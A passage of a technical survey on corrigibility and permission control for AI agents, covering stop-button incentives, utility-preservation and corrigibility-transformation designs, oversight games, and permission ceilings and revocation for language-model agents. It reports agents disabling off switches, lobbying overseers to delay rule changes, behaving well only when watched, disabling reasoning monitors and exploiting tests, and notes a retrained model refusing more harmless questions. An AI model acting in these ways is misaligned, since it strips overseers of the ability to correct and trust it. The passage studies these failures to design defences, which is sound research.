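The incentive to block is stronger for a more patient robot, meaning one with a higher γ. If the withdrawal is permanent and the robot makes one delivery per step, it loses 4 per delivery, for a discounted total of 40 at γ = 0.9. Blocking is then worthwhile once p exceeds 1/40, or 1/400 at γ = 0.99. A robot that earned almost the same by either route would have little reason to block. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises theorems showing that patience and the ability to tell good options from bad ones make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate a stop button. The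 paper therefore argues for permissions and other outside controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory is worth 10 whether or not the manager would close it. But a withdrawal may be a sign that something is wrong there. Suppose the laboratory is worth only v when the manager would close it. At p = 0.5, blocking then earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5v − 1, which beats 8 only if v is above 8. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly distinguishes between an agent with a settled goal, which loses from human override, and an agent that is uncertain about its goal, which can benefit from it. The paper conjectures that agents usually have settled goals, but notes that no result decides the matter.

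The incentive to block the channel also disappears if the robot plans as though today's permitted set will last. It then values leaving the channel alone at 10 and blocking it at 9, so it doesn't block the channel. Some learning algorithms plan this way without anyone intending it.

### Which learning algorithms ignore interference

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose executed action may differ from the one they chose. Their *Modified-Action MDP* adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that an agent with policy π executes action a in state s. The mask described earlier is one such function. Because the function may depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who tests how the agent behaves elsewhere before letting it act.

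An agent can avoid a supervisor's interference in two ways. It can steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also choose a policy that doesn't trigger the interference, and they call the incentive to do that an *adversarial policy incentive*.

Whether an algorithm learns to do either depends on how it values the next state:

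- Q-learning uses the value of the best action there, whether or not the agent would get to execute it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, before any modification.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually executes.
- Evolution strategies don't value states at all. They try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward.

Suppose the robot keeps choosing the laboratory, and half the time a supervisor makes it take the hallway instead. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa assign the mail room a value of 10, as if the supervisor did not exist, so giving up 1 unit of reward to prevent the interference appears to gain nothing. Empirical Sarsa assigns the mail room a value of 8, so it learns to give up that unit and prevent the interference.

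Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the unmodified MDP if the agent keeps executing every action in every state. A permanent mask would break that condition. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and sometimes they don't.

The result also depends on what the algorithm observes. If it observes only the action it proposed, it treats the interference as part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to avoid it. The same happens if the designer includes the permitted set in the state, because the agent then has the information it needs to protect its permissions.

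In one experiment, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it got the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task properly earned a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1 more. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the agent received a reward of −3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs gave the same result. The last column follows from these rewards.

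| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that always completed the task would average a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be preferable, because the supervisor can immediately see that the reward is flawed.

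But ignoring interference is not always safe. In a second test, the agent could disable an off switch, and in a third, it could drink whisky that made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. When a supervisor's corrections and damage to the agent both take the form of modified actions, an agent that doesn't anticipate the corrections won't anticipate the damage.

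These results assume that the learning algorithm stays fixed. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a learner that edits its own update rule until human corrections have almost no effect on it, while its performance on the task still looks good.

### Compensating the agent for the change

A designer can also remove the incentive on purpose. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) adds a safety layer to an agent whose reward function authorised people can replace through an input terminal. A reward function can stand in for a permitted set if it gives every forbidden action a large negative reward. Authorised people can then withdraw a permission by uploading a new function.

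Let r_old and r_new be the reward functions before and after an upload. V_old(s) and V_new(s) are the best expected totals the agent could earn from state s if the respective function stayed in force forever. At the step when the function changes, the agent receives

r_new(s, s′) + V_old(s) − V_new(s),

and after that simply r_new. When the manager closes the laboratory, V_old is 10 and V_new is 6, so the robot takes the hallway for 6 and receives a compensation of 4. (The compensation is only a number in its calculations.) Leaving the channel alone is now worth 10 at any p, and blocking is still worth 9.

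The same holds in general. From the moment of change, the most the agent can expect is V_new + V_old − V_new = V_old, which is what it would have expected without the change. It therefore always takes the action that would be best if the current function lasted forever. Holtman proves this for any MDP, provided the terminal correctly records the previous function. A further result is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals, provided the stored signal affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

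Holtman tested the layer in a simulated car factory. At first, the agent gets a reward of 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After six steps, people decide that the reward for a petrol car should be −2. The agent can build ten cars per step, or build nine and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. Without the layer, it lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and when a single effort delayed the change by two steps or more, the change did not happen within the 25 steps. With the layer, it never lobbied.

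The agent did lobby in a second version, in which people eventually attack the factory and disable its petrol equipment if they see it ignore their update. The agent computes V_old for a hypothetical future in which it keeps building petrol cars, which would provoke that attack. Lobbying in the real world can then raise the compensation. The agent lobbied only at intermediate levels of lobbying power, and Holtman doubts that any design can remove such incentives in every real case.

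Planning as though nothing will change has its own drawbacks, which Holtman compares to bureaucratic blindness. In one simulation, the agent stopped production just before the update to build extra petrol equipment that it never used. In Holtman (2020), *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, an earlier version of the agent would not give up even one car to save the electric assembly line it was about to need. This was solved by adding a large penalty for letting its prospects under the new rules fall below a minimum. Similarly, the office robot would drive into the laboratory even if it knew that the laboratory was about to close, because its plan leaves the closure out. Something else, such as a backup plan checked by a gatekeeper, has to make sure that it can get out again.

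The layer doesn't protect its hardware either. In the earlier paper, the agent left its stop button alone if disabling it reduced production even slightly, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and was willing to disable it for a 1% gain. Designers must therefore ensure that the agent loses something by interfering. The agent would also delete its compensation term for a bribe of six petrol cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering its reward function, the bribe had to be 5,006 cars.

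### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) defines a goal as *corrigible* if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where updates sent through designated channels never changed its goal. The robot's original goal is not corrigible at p = 0.5, because blocking is its best action only when the manager's message would take effect.

The transformation turns almost any goal into a corrigible one:

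1. Give the agent a free choice, with every action, between accepting and refusing updates.
2. Estimate Q(s, a, refuse), the total reward it would earn under the original goal by taking action a and refusing.
3. Reward it with that estimate whether it refuses or accepts, and add a small bonus δ if it accepts.
4. Give this reward as soon as it chooses, and let it care about nothing later.

Because refusing is free, blocking the message becomes a waste of effort. Because the reward is the same either way apart from the bonus, refusing becomes pointless too. For the robot at p = 0.5, with δ = 0.5:

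| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the channel alone, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the channel alone, accept | 8 | 10.5 |
| Block the message, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Block the message, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

Hudson's main theorem applies to every goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. The transformed goal is corrigible, and until the first update signal, an agent with that goal earns as much as it would with the original. The claim about earnings assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. People may well treat a corrigible agent differently, but Hudson expects this to benefit the agent. As in Holtman's design, blocking an update must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it may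 block one by chance.

An extension covers agents that build other agents. It penalises them for creating any agent that would resist updates, and it assumes that the designer can list the actions that create such agents. The basic design also gives the agent the ability to refuse updates, and the agent may do so if training produces a different goal from the intended one.

In a grid-world test, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown request 90% of the time, unless it first pressed a button to disable the tile. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown 89% of the time, close to the maximum. None of the four alternatives exceeded 10%. One of these forced the agent to obey any request, which led it to press the button and prevent the request in 62.5% of runs. In a second test, a large reward for each accepted update worked almost as well as the transformation,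 but the agent often ignored nearby fruit to go and trigger an update.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected this plan. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time, but the rate fell to 1% when the instructions described the transformed goal. Hudson did not train the models on this goal, so the result shows only that they can follow it when it is described to them. They also still tried to exploit the tests in about 92% of cases, as often as before. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that accepting correction does not imply doing good, nor does doing good imply accepting correction.

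### Letting the agent choose when to ask

Both constructions change the agent's goal, whereas *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves a trained agent's policy fixed and adds a separate choice about oversight. At each step, the policy proposes an action. The agent decides whether to *play* (act on the proposal) or *ask*, while the human decides whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so human control depends on the agent's incentive to ask.

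The main theorem applies to *Markov potential games*. In such a game, a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives: whenever one player changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. The values then have the form

V_agent = Φ + U_agent(human's policy) and V_human = Φ + U_human(agent's policy).

The theorem also requires the *ask-burden assumption* that U_human never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing. Under this assumption, if such a switch in one state doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the human's either. The switch leaves U_agent unchanged, so if the agent's value hasn't fallen, Φ cannot have fallen. U_human hasn't fallen either, by assumption, so the human's value, Φ + U_human, hasn't fallen.

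Without the ask-burden assumption, the robot can raise its own value while lowering the manager's. Suppose the two share the reward for deliveries, and asking reduces each one's reward by 1 because it takes time. The manager also gains 3 from each request, because it reveals where the robot is. If the robot plays instead of asking, its own value rises from 9 to 10 and the manager's falls from 12 to 10. The game still has a potential, but the robot's reward doesn't include the manager's gain from the request.

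The harm can be greater if the robot and the manager disagree about the action itself. Suppose the laboratory route is worth 10 to the robot and −20 to the manager, who has noticed a spill. Being asked lowers the manager's utility by 1. The manager oversees half the time, and oversight always leads to a shutdown, which is worth 0 to both.

| | Robot's value | Manager's value |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 5 | −11 |
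| Robot plays | 10 | −20 |

Playing raises the robot's payoff by 5 and lowers the manager's by 9. Overman and Bayati also analyse this shutdown-only protocol, and rule out such cases by assuming that the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. In a single decision like this one, a potential requires the stricter condition that the action is worth exactly the same to both.

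Approximate agreement gives weaker guarantees. If the two players' values never differ by more than δ, a switch to playing that gains the agent more than 2δ also benefits the human. In the spill example, δ is at least 30, so the manager can't conclude anything from a gain of 5. If the players' rewards are identical except for private terms of at most κ per step, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). For κ = 0.1, this bound is 4 at γ = 0.9 and 40 at γ = 0.99.

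The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that penalises asking, overseeing and unsafe actions. The theorem is then trivial, because whatever benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. The difficult part is writing a reward that includes everything the human cares about.

With this reward, the players learned to divide the work. In a grid world, the fixed policy led through lava that had appeared after its training, and the human could only substitute a random safe move. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent ended up asking in 28% of steps. In simulated office and household tasks, it asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. A language model played the human in these tasks, so those results don't show how reliably a person would oversee the agent.

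### Influencing the people who set the rules

An agent can also gain by getting its permissions loosened. Suppose the laboratory is closed and the manager will open it with probability 0.2. The robot can give up 1 unit of reward to lobby the manager, which raises the probability to 0.6. After subtracting that unit, its expected reward rises from 6.8 to 7.4, so the robot gains by lobbying even if the manager had good reasons for the closure. In Holtman's factory, the rewards alone determined which way the agent lobbied. When the reward for electric cars after the change was 2.5 instead of 1, the agent lobbied to bring the change forward.

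Holtman warns that agents that learn from human feedback have the same incentive to seek amendments that remove barriers, and that the risk is greatest if an amendment can make the agent less willing to accept later ones. An agent can persuade people without making false claims. The testers who approved a coding agent's commands refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so an agent rewarded for approvals could gain by asking many harmless questions first.

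The compensation term also works when permissions are loosened. If the manager opens the laboratory, V_old − V_new is 6 − 10 = −4, which cancels the robot's gain. The basic form of Hudson's transformation also removes the incentive to persuade the manager, because the robot's reward assumes that it refuses the new permission. But Hudson suggests a variant for updates that serve the original goal, as looser permissions do. In this variant, the reward uses the value of accepting or refusing, whichever is higher. The incentive then returns, because persuasion is again worth 7.4 and doing nothing 6.8.

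Removing the incentive completely also stops the robot from asking for new permissions, because it expects no benefit from them. In the first section's example, asking the manager was worth 7.2, compared with 6 for using the hallway at once. If the robot plans as though the laboratory will stay closed, asking only delays the delivery and is worth 5.4. A designer who wants the agent to ask useful questions has to let it value the answers and limit its influence on them in some other way. Zhang and colleagues' robot can choose which feature to ask about, but in their model the answer depends only on what the user wants.

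Some influence is also desirable. A robot that sees a chemical spill should tell the manager, even though the manager will then close the laboratory. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that agents not cause shutdown requests, because it may be better for an agent to encourage one if its actions would lead to catastrophe. A robot with Holtman's layer has no reason to hide the spill, but it also has no reason to report it if reporting takes any time. The designer would have to reward reports separately, without giving the robot an incentive to raise false alarms.

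## How do permissions change for language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to read a file, run a command, send an email or place an order. A(s) therefore contains every call that the agent's tools accept, with every possible argument, and A_k(s) contains the calls the agent is currently permitted to make.

A language-model agent's permitted action set is spread across access rights, approvals and written rules, and nobody writes it out in full. Access rights are credentials and settings that a service checks before it responds. In an approval, a person confirms a particular sensitive operation or extends what the agent may do. Written rules include policies such as an airline's conditions for refunds. Software can check access rights and recorded approvals, but the model itself usually has to interpret the written rules.

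Suppose an assistant must write a report from customer records and email it to one client after a colleague reviews it. The action "send" belongs to A_k(s) only after the review, so the state s must include what has already happened in the task. Permission for one step also doesn't carry over to the next. The assistant may read the records, but it needs separate permission to upload them to an outside service for analysis, because that discloses them to another party.

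The update rule also has to check where an input comes from. If one of the records contains the sentence "send a copy to this address", the assistant has only observed text, and its permissions stay the same. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a trusted directory can supply the client's address but has no authority to approve a second recipient. Only messages from people or systems with that authority count as h_k.

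Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, warns that a stored credential may still give access long after the user meant it to lapse. The agent's goal can change too. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask in *MI9* whether an agent should keep its database access once it has moved from analysing data to configuring systems. Their framework re-evaluates permissions when the goal changes and, by default, forbids goal changes that would put the agent in a higher risk category.

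### A ceiling that the agent cannot raise

The simplest safe update rule only ever removes permissions:

A_(k+1)(s) = A_k(s) ∩ R_k(s),

where R_k(s) is the set of calls that the new input still allows. Intersections give the same result in any order and any number of times, so it does no harm if two restrictions arrive in the wrong order or one arrives twice. Nothing the agent says can add a permission. Some credentials work this way when an agent delegates work. The agent can add restrictions to a signed token before passing it to a sub-agent, but the sub-agent cannot remove them.

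However, an agent often needs more authority later in a long task. A coding agent may only need to edit and test code while fixing a bug, but then need permission to publish the fix. If the user grants every permission at the start, the agent has too much authority for most of the session, but if the user grants only a few, it gets stuck or keeps interrupting the user to ask for more.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, let the permitted set grow again, but only below a fixed ceiling. When the user grants authority, the grant fixes a ceiling B and an initial set inside it. Later, the system running the agent can propose a new set at any time, and an external monitor applies

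P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B,

where P_t^prop is the proposed set and P_t the active one. A proposal that only removes permissions always takes effect. One that adds any must first meet an evidence condition written into the grant, even if it removes others at the same time. Only a new grant from the user can change B.

Suppose the coding agent's ceiling is to read, edit, test and push code to a branch, and that pushing requires passing tests:

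| Event | Proposed set | Active set |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | read, edit, test | read, edit, test |
| Tests pass | read, edit, test, push, deploy | read, edit, test, push |
| Code goes to a reviewer | read | read |

Passing the tests cannot give the agent permission to deploy, because deployment lies above the ceiling. If the agent can write the tests itself, they are also weak evidence for granting permission to push. Zhang and Zhang treat B as the only security guarantee in that case. To guarantee a tighter limit than B, the grant must depend on something the agent cannot produce, such as an independent evaluation or a new signature from a person.

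Their proof that the agent stays below the ceiling is a chain of inclusions:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P_t ⊆ B.

The monitor checks the second inclusion at each call, and the formula for P_t guarantees the third. The proof assumes the first, which can fail without any visible change in the agent's requests. For example, if somebody replaces a local test program with one that uploads its results, "run the tests" now also sends data over the network. The proof further assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that sub-agents' authority also stays under a ceiling set by a user, and that the agent cannot alter the monitor.

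A grant also lists the kinds of change to the agent or its situation under which it remains valid. Zhang and Zhang call this list the *transition envelope*. Relevant changes include a new model, tool, or sub-agent, a move from testing to deployment, a weaker sandbox, and text from a web page that the agent saves as a lasting instruction. If a change outside the list occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected call, even if that call would be below the ceiling. Without this condition, a user who trusted one agent with a repository could later find a quite different agent using the same permission. Suspension can interrupt a task halfway, so the designer still has to arrange a safe handover.

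Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model without experiments, and they let the user choose the ceiling B. A high ceiling guarantees little, but a low one interrupts useful work. Because the ceiling limits each effect separately, an agent permitted to read confidential files and send email can still email what it has read.

### Why a list of allowed calls is not enough

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give an example in which three tool calls are each allowed but one order is not. An agent diagnosing a failed software deployment may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review of it, and direct live traffic to it. The agent must not direct live traffic to that version before it records the review.

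- Permitted: select, review, direct traffic.
- Forbidden: select, direct traffic.

Both sequences end with the same call, so a fixed list of allowed calls that keeps no record of earlier ones either blocks the permitted sequence or allows the forbidden one. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the review has happened would be enough to distinguish them.

An agent can arrive at the forbidden sequence by changing its own subgoals. It might begin with "find out why the deployment failed", replace this with "get the live service to respond", and leave out the review because the new goal doesn't mention it. Zhu and Wang therefore check each new or revised subgoal before it takes effect. Let L be the set of call sequences the user has approved, including their partial versions, and let t be the calls made so far. The continuations that L still allows are

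t⁻¹L = {u : t followed by u is in L}.

A subgoal with possible continuations K_child passes this part of the check only if

K_child ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L,

where K_parent contains the continuations allowed under the goal it belongs to. Once the agent has selected the unreviewed version, t⁻¹L contains "review, direct traffic" but not "direct traffic" alone. The check rejects the revised subgoal before the agent touches live traffic. Because each subgoal's continuations must lie within its parent's, the agent cannot gain authority by dividing a task into smaller parts.

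A subgoal must also stay within its parent's resources, keep any unfinished obligations and define success in a way that still serves the parent goal. If the rules or data change after this check, the agent needs a new authorization before its next protected call. The software checks again immediately before each call and blocks the call if it cannot reach a decision.

Zhu and Wang compared this mechanism with simpler ones on 48 pairs of workflows. In each pair, one version kept to the user's task and the other drifted from it. Every mechanism let all 48 on-task versions finish. The table shows the results for the 48 that drifted.

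| Mechanism | Completed without being stopped or flagged | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed calls, no memory | 44 | 33 |
| List of calls and resources for each goal | 39 | 33 |
| Check of each step's stated purpose | 39 | 33 |
| Check of the final state | 11 | 33 |
| Check of the whole sequence | 11 | 0 |
| Full mechanism | 0 | 0 |

Checking the final state detected all 33 forbidden states, but only after they had occurred. Checking whole sequences prevented them, so memory accounts for most of the improvement. The sequence check missed 11 cases because their violations don't appear in the order of calls. Five used resources outside the task, five relied on an outdated authorization, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence. The full mechanism stopped 38 of the 48 workflows before their first protected call.

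Zhu and Wang also ran 32 cases, with 258 calls in total, through the tool-calling code of two public agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Every decision matched the expected one. A script chose the calls, so this test shows that the mechanism can be connected to existing software, but not how a language model would respond to a refusal. The workflows were also built for the study, so 33 out of 48 is not an estimate of how often real agents go wrong.

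Decisions about subgoals were fast in these small cases, taking a median of 84 microseconds. But the number of sequences can grow quickly when subgoals run side by side. Two independent subgoals of five calls each can interleave in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways, just under the implementation's limit of 256 sequences for a combined goal. Three such subgoals can interleave in 756,756 ways. The user or a trusted service must also approve the task in a structured form, because the mechanism ignores free text.

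### Withdrawing a permission that has already spread

A correct authorization decision can be out of date by the time the approved call takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of its permissions and placed in a queue. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version number rises to 42. The component that submits orders compares the two numbers and rejects the order. To trade, the agent must request authorization again under version 42.

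Shajari's version number corresponds to k, since it advances only when the permitted set changes. The set can shrink without anybody editing a rule. For example, an agent may have permission to trade on its own because tests showed it performs well in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, those tests no longer apply, and the agent may have to trade smaller amounts, ask for approval or only make recommendations. It can regain its authority, up to a ceiling the user has set, once suitable evidence is available again. Shajari tested the design only in trading, with a simulated broker.

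Comparing version numbers is harder when a task is spread across several services. Suppose an agent buys laboratory supplies with a manager's permission. It has given a sub-agent a copy of its credential, put an order in a queue and reserved stock with a supplier. The manager withdraws permission, the agent confirms that it has cancelled the task, and its program exits. The queued order can still go through, because nobody has told the supplier to refuse it.

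Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, divide a withdrawal into two stages. The first is a *cut* in the central record of permissions, after which nobody can issue, extend or delegate authority under the old version. The second is a *fence* at each service where calls take effect, which makes that service reject any call that relies on the old version. Services receive the update at different times, so during a withdrawal no single k(t) describes the whole system. The supplier may still be applying A_k after the central record has moved on to A_(k+1).

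| What the withdrawal encounters | Result |
|---|---|
| The sub-agent tries to delegate its authority after the cut | The central record refuses |
| The supplier accepted an order before its fence | The order stands, and the supplier must issue a receipt |
| A queued order reaches the supplier after its fence | The supplier rejects the order |
| A second manager had independently authorized the sub-agent's work | The work may continue after a formal transfer to that manager's authority |
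| A service can neither list its pending work nor block old calls | Nobody can confirm that the withdrawal is complete |

The independent authorization in the fourth row must be sufficient on its own. If the work needed both managers' approval, it must stop when either withdraws theirs. Even if one manager's approval is enough, the system must record the transfer. Otherwise, the sub-agent could keep using the withdrawn authority under another name.

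Revocation is complete when every relevant service has installed its fence and the system has accounted for all work that depended on the old authority. Each call accepted before a fence needs a receipt. Each remaining credential, queue entry or sub-task must have ended, lost the power to cause further effects, or moved to an independent authority. Each message in transit at the time of the cut must have a recorded outcome. Two services can accurately report empty queues and still miss a message between them, if one checks its outgoing queue just before sending the message and the other checks its incoming queue just before the message arrives.

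Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore returns one of three verdicts: complete, not complete, or indeterminate. It returns "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and waiting longer never changes that verdict to "complete".

A complete revocation prevents new effects under the withdrawn authority, but it does not reverse old ones. Orders that the supplier accepted before its fence took effect remain accepted, and the agent still has any information it has read. A physical consequence, such as a delivery, may occur after the revocation is complete. If the manager wants to return the goods, someone needs permission to do so.

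The tests consisted of 17 cases in a local simulation. In the two cases with only a cancellation, the worker program confirmed the cancellation, but its scheduled call still took effect. A cut without a fence did not stop the call either. With a cut and a fence, the service rejected the call in both cases. It also rejected the call after a restart and when another program held an outdated copy of the permissions. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately altered records. The tests did not include a live service, so they do not show how many real suppliers, banks or email providers can install such a fence and report what they have accepted.

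### Rules that the agent has to interpret

External checks need conditions that software can evaluate, but organisations usually write their rules for people. In *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), an airline's written rules let travel insurance cover cancellation "given health or weather reasons", but the airline intends it to cover any legitimate unforeseen circumstance. An agent that follows the text exactly will refuse refunds that the airline wants to give.

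Choi and colleagues represent the rules as a function that returns "permit" or "deny" for each state and tool call, which is another way of writing A_k(s). They compare the function the text describes with the one the organisation intends, and call each disagreement a gap. In their examples, gaps arise when an illustrative list looks complete, or when the text omits an exception or adds an unnecessary condition. For instance, the airline's text offers compensation to passengers with a delayed flight who want to change or cancel, but the airline wants to compensate eligible passengers whether or not they want to do either.

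PolicyBank tries to close these gaps by changing the agent's notes, not the model or the original text. The notes have an entry for each thing a tool can do, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each entry states when it applies, what the agent must verify, who is eligible and what to do. The agent looks up the relevant entries during a conversation. Afterwards, a second model reads the record and a developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the notes unchanged. Choi and colleagues intend this for testing before release, when a trusted developer can review the agent's behaviour.

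They found ten tasks in an existing customer-service benchmark that agents failed because of such gaps, seven for an airline and three for a shop. For each one they wrote three variations, which the agent received directly after the original. The variations therefore test whether a single correction carries over to similar cases. These are the airline results for the model Gemini 3 Pro, depending on the feedback it received:

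| Feedback | Success rate on a single attempt | Success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, original rules only | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| Exact clarification written by a person | 90% | 87% |

An agent that receives only "fail" learns that something was wrong but not which rule it misread. An explanation raised the success rate on a single attempt from 31% to 74%, and the agent succeeded on all four attempts in about half of the cases. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, improved from 30% without the notes to 72% with notes and explanations. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 65% and 70% on the benchmark's original airline tasks with every type of feedback, so the corrections did little harm there.

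One update temporarily added an action to A_k that the airline had never wanted to allow. After the agent refused a legitimate insurance claim, the second model widened the relevant entry. This fixed the variations of that task but also permitted a cancellation for which the passenger was not eligible. The developer's feedback on that case led to a further revision that separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. Such an error does no damage during testing, but in a live system it could lead to refunds the airline does not owe.

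### Retraining a model on revised rules

A developer can instead train revised rules into the model. In *Governance in Motion*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) present COCOA, a method that revises a set of written rules and retrains the model as it goes. They applied it to Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The rules govern what the model may say to users, so the experiments don't involve tool calls.

The method starts with no rules. The model answers questions designed to provoke harmful replies, and a second model judges the answers. If an answer is unacceptable, the judge writes a new rule, and the first model tries again with that rule in its prompt. Successful second attempts become training examples. After every batch of 1,024 questions, the developers retrain the model on these examples and add the new rules to the set. When there are too many rules, the method merges similar ones. After about 16,000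 questions, the rules stay fixed, and the developers train the model with reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores its answers against the relevant rules.

The table separates the effect of training from that of placing relevant rules in the prompt. Higher is better in every column.

| Version | SafeRLHF (safety) | StrongReject (resisting attempts to bypass safeguards) | XSTest (answering harmless questions) |
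|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.76% | 0.741 | 92.8% |
| Original model, rules in prompt | 87.46% | 0.832 | 88.4% |
| Trained model | 85.19% | 0.894 | 83.6% |
| Trained model, rules in prompt | 90.64% | 0.935 | 82.4% |

The full system was safer than the original model but refused more harmless questions, so in shielding terms it was less permissive. It scored 10.4 percentage points lower than the original on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous. Most of that drop came from training, since putting the rules in the prompt without training lowered the score by only 4.4 points.

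Putting the rules in the prompt also provided, by itself, about three quarters of the total gain on SafeRLHF and just under half of the gain on StrongReject. A developer who needs a new rule to take effect today can therefore add it to the prompt and retrain later, if at all. Selecting the relevant rules matters because the model did worse when its prompt contained the whole set.

COCOA is better suited to adding rules than to withdrawing them. It merges similar rules but has no step for removing rules that no longer apply. A developer can quickly delete a rule from the prompt, but a model trained to follow that rule may still refuse the requests it prohibited. To restore the old behaviour, the developer would probably have to retrain the model on examples where it should now answer.

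### Choosing where to make a change

External checks and interpreted rules have largely opposite strengths.

| | Speed of an update | Vague rules | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check outside the model | from the next call at each service that has the new set | only after somebody turns them into exact conditions | every call complies, if the checks cover every effect and describe it correctly |
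| Notes that the agent consults | after the review of a task | yes, and feedback can improve the reading | none, only a measured success rate |
| Retraining | after a round of training | yes | none, only measured scores |

The lack of a guarantee in the last two rows matters in practice. With explanations, PolicyBank still failed about a quarter of attempts on the affected airline tasks, though a failure there can be either a wrong refusal or a wrong permission. Anthropic's automated reviewer for its coding agent also missed some dangerous commands. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model after safety tests, citing a Wall Street Journal account that mentioned trouble staying within authorized tasks.

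These experiments also provide little evidence about whether a model obeys when someone withdraws a permission during a task. PolicyBank's corrections arrive between tasks, and the examples that Choi and colleagues describe in detail all permit something the text had forbidden. In five of Zhu and Wang's workflows, an authorization goes out of date during a task, but the external check stopped the call, so the model's obedience wasn't tested. An agent like PolicyBank's might also miss such a change, because it decides when to look up its notes and may keep relying on the old version of an entry it read early in the conversation. An agent that does notice the change may have an incentive to resist it.

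A designer can use both approaches by permitting a call only if the external check allows it and the model judges that it complies with the written rules. Suppose an airline's software limits refunds to $500 per booking, and the agent decides whether a passenger's reason counts as unforeseen. If the agent misreads the rule, it may refuse a legitimate claim or pay an invalid one, but it cannot pay more than $500 per booking. Zhang and Zhang use judgements about the user's goal in the same way, so a mistaken judgement may block a useful call but cannot allow one that the external check forbids.

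With both in place, a withdrawal that must take effect at once should go in the external check because, as with the office robot, learning of a withdrawal late is more serious than learning of a new permission late. A clarification that permits more within the ceiling can go in the agent's notes.
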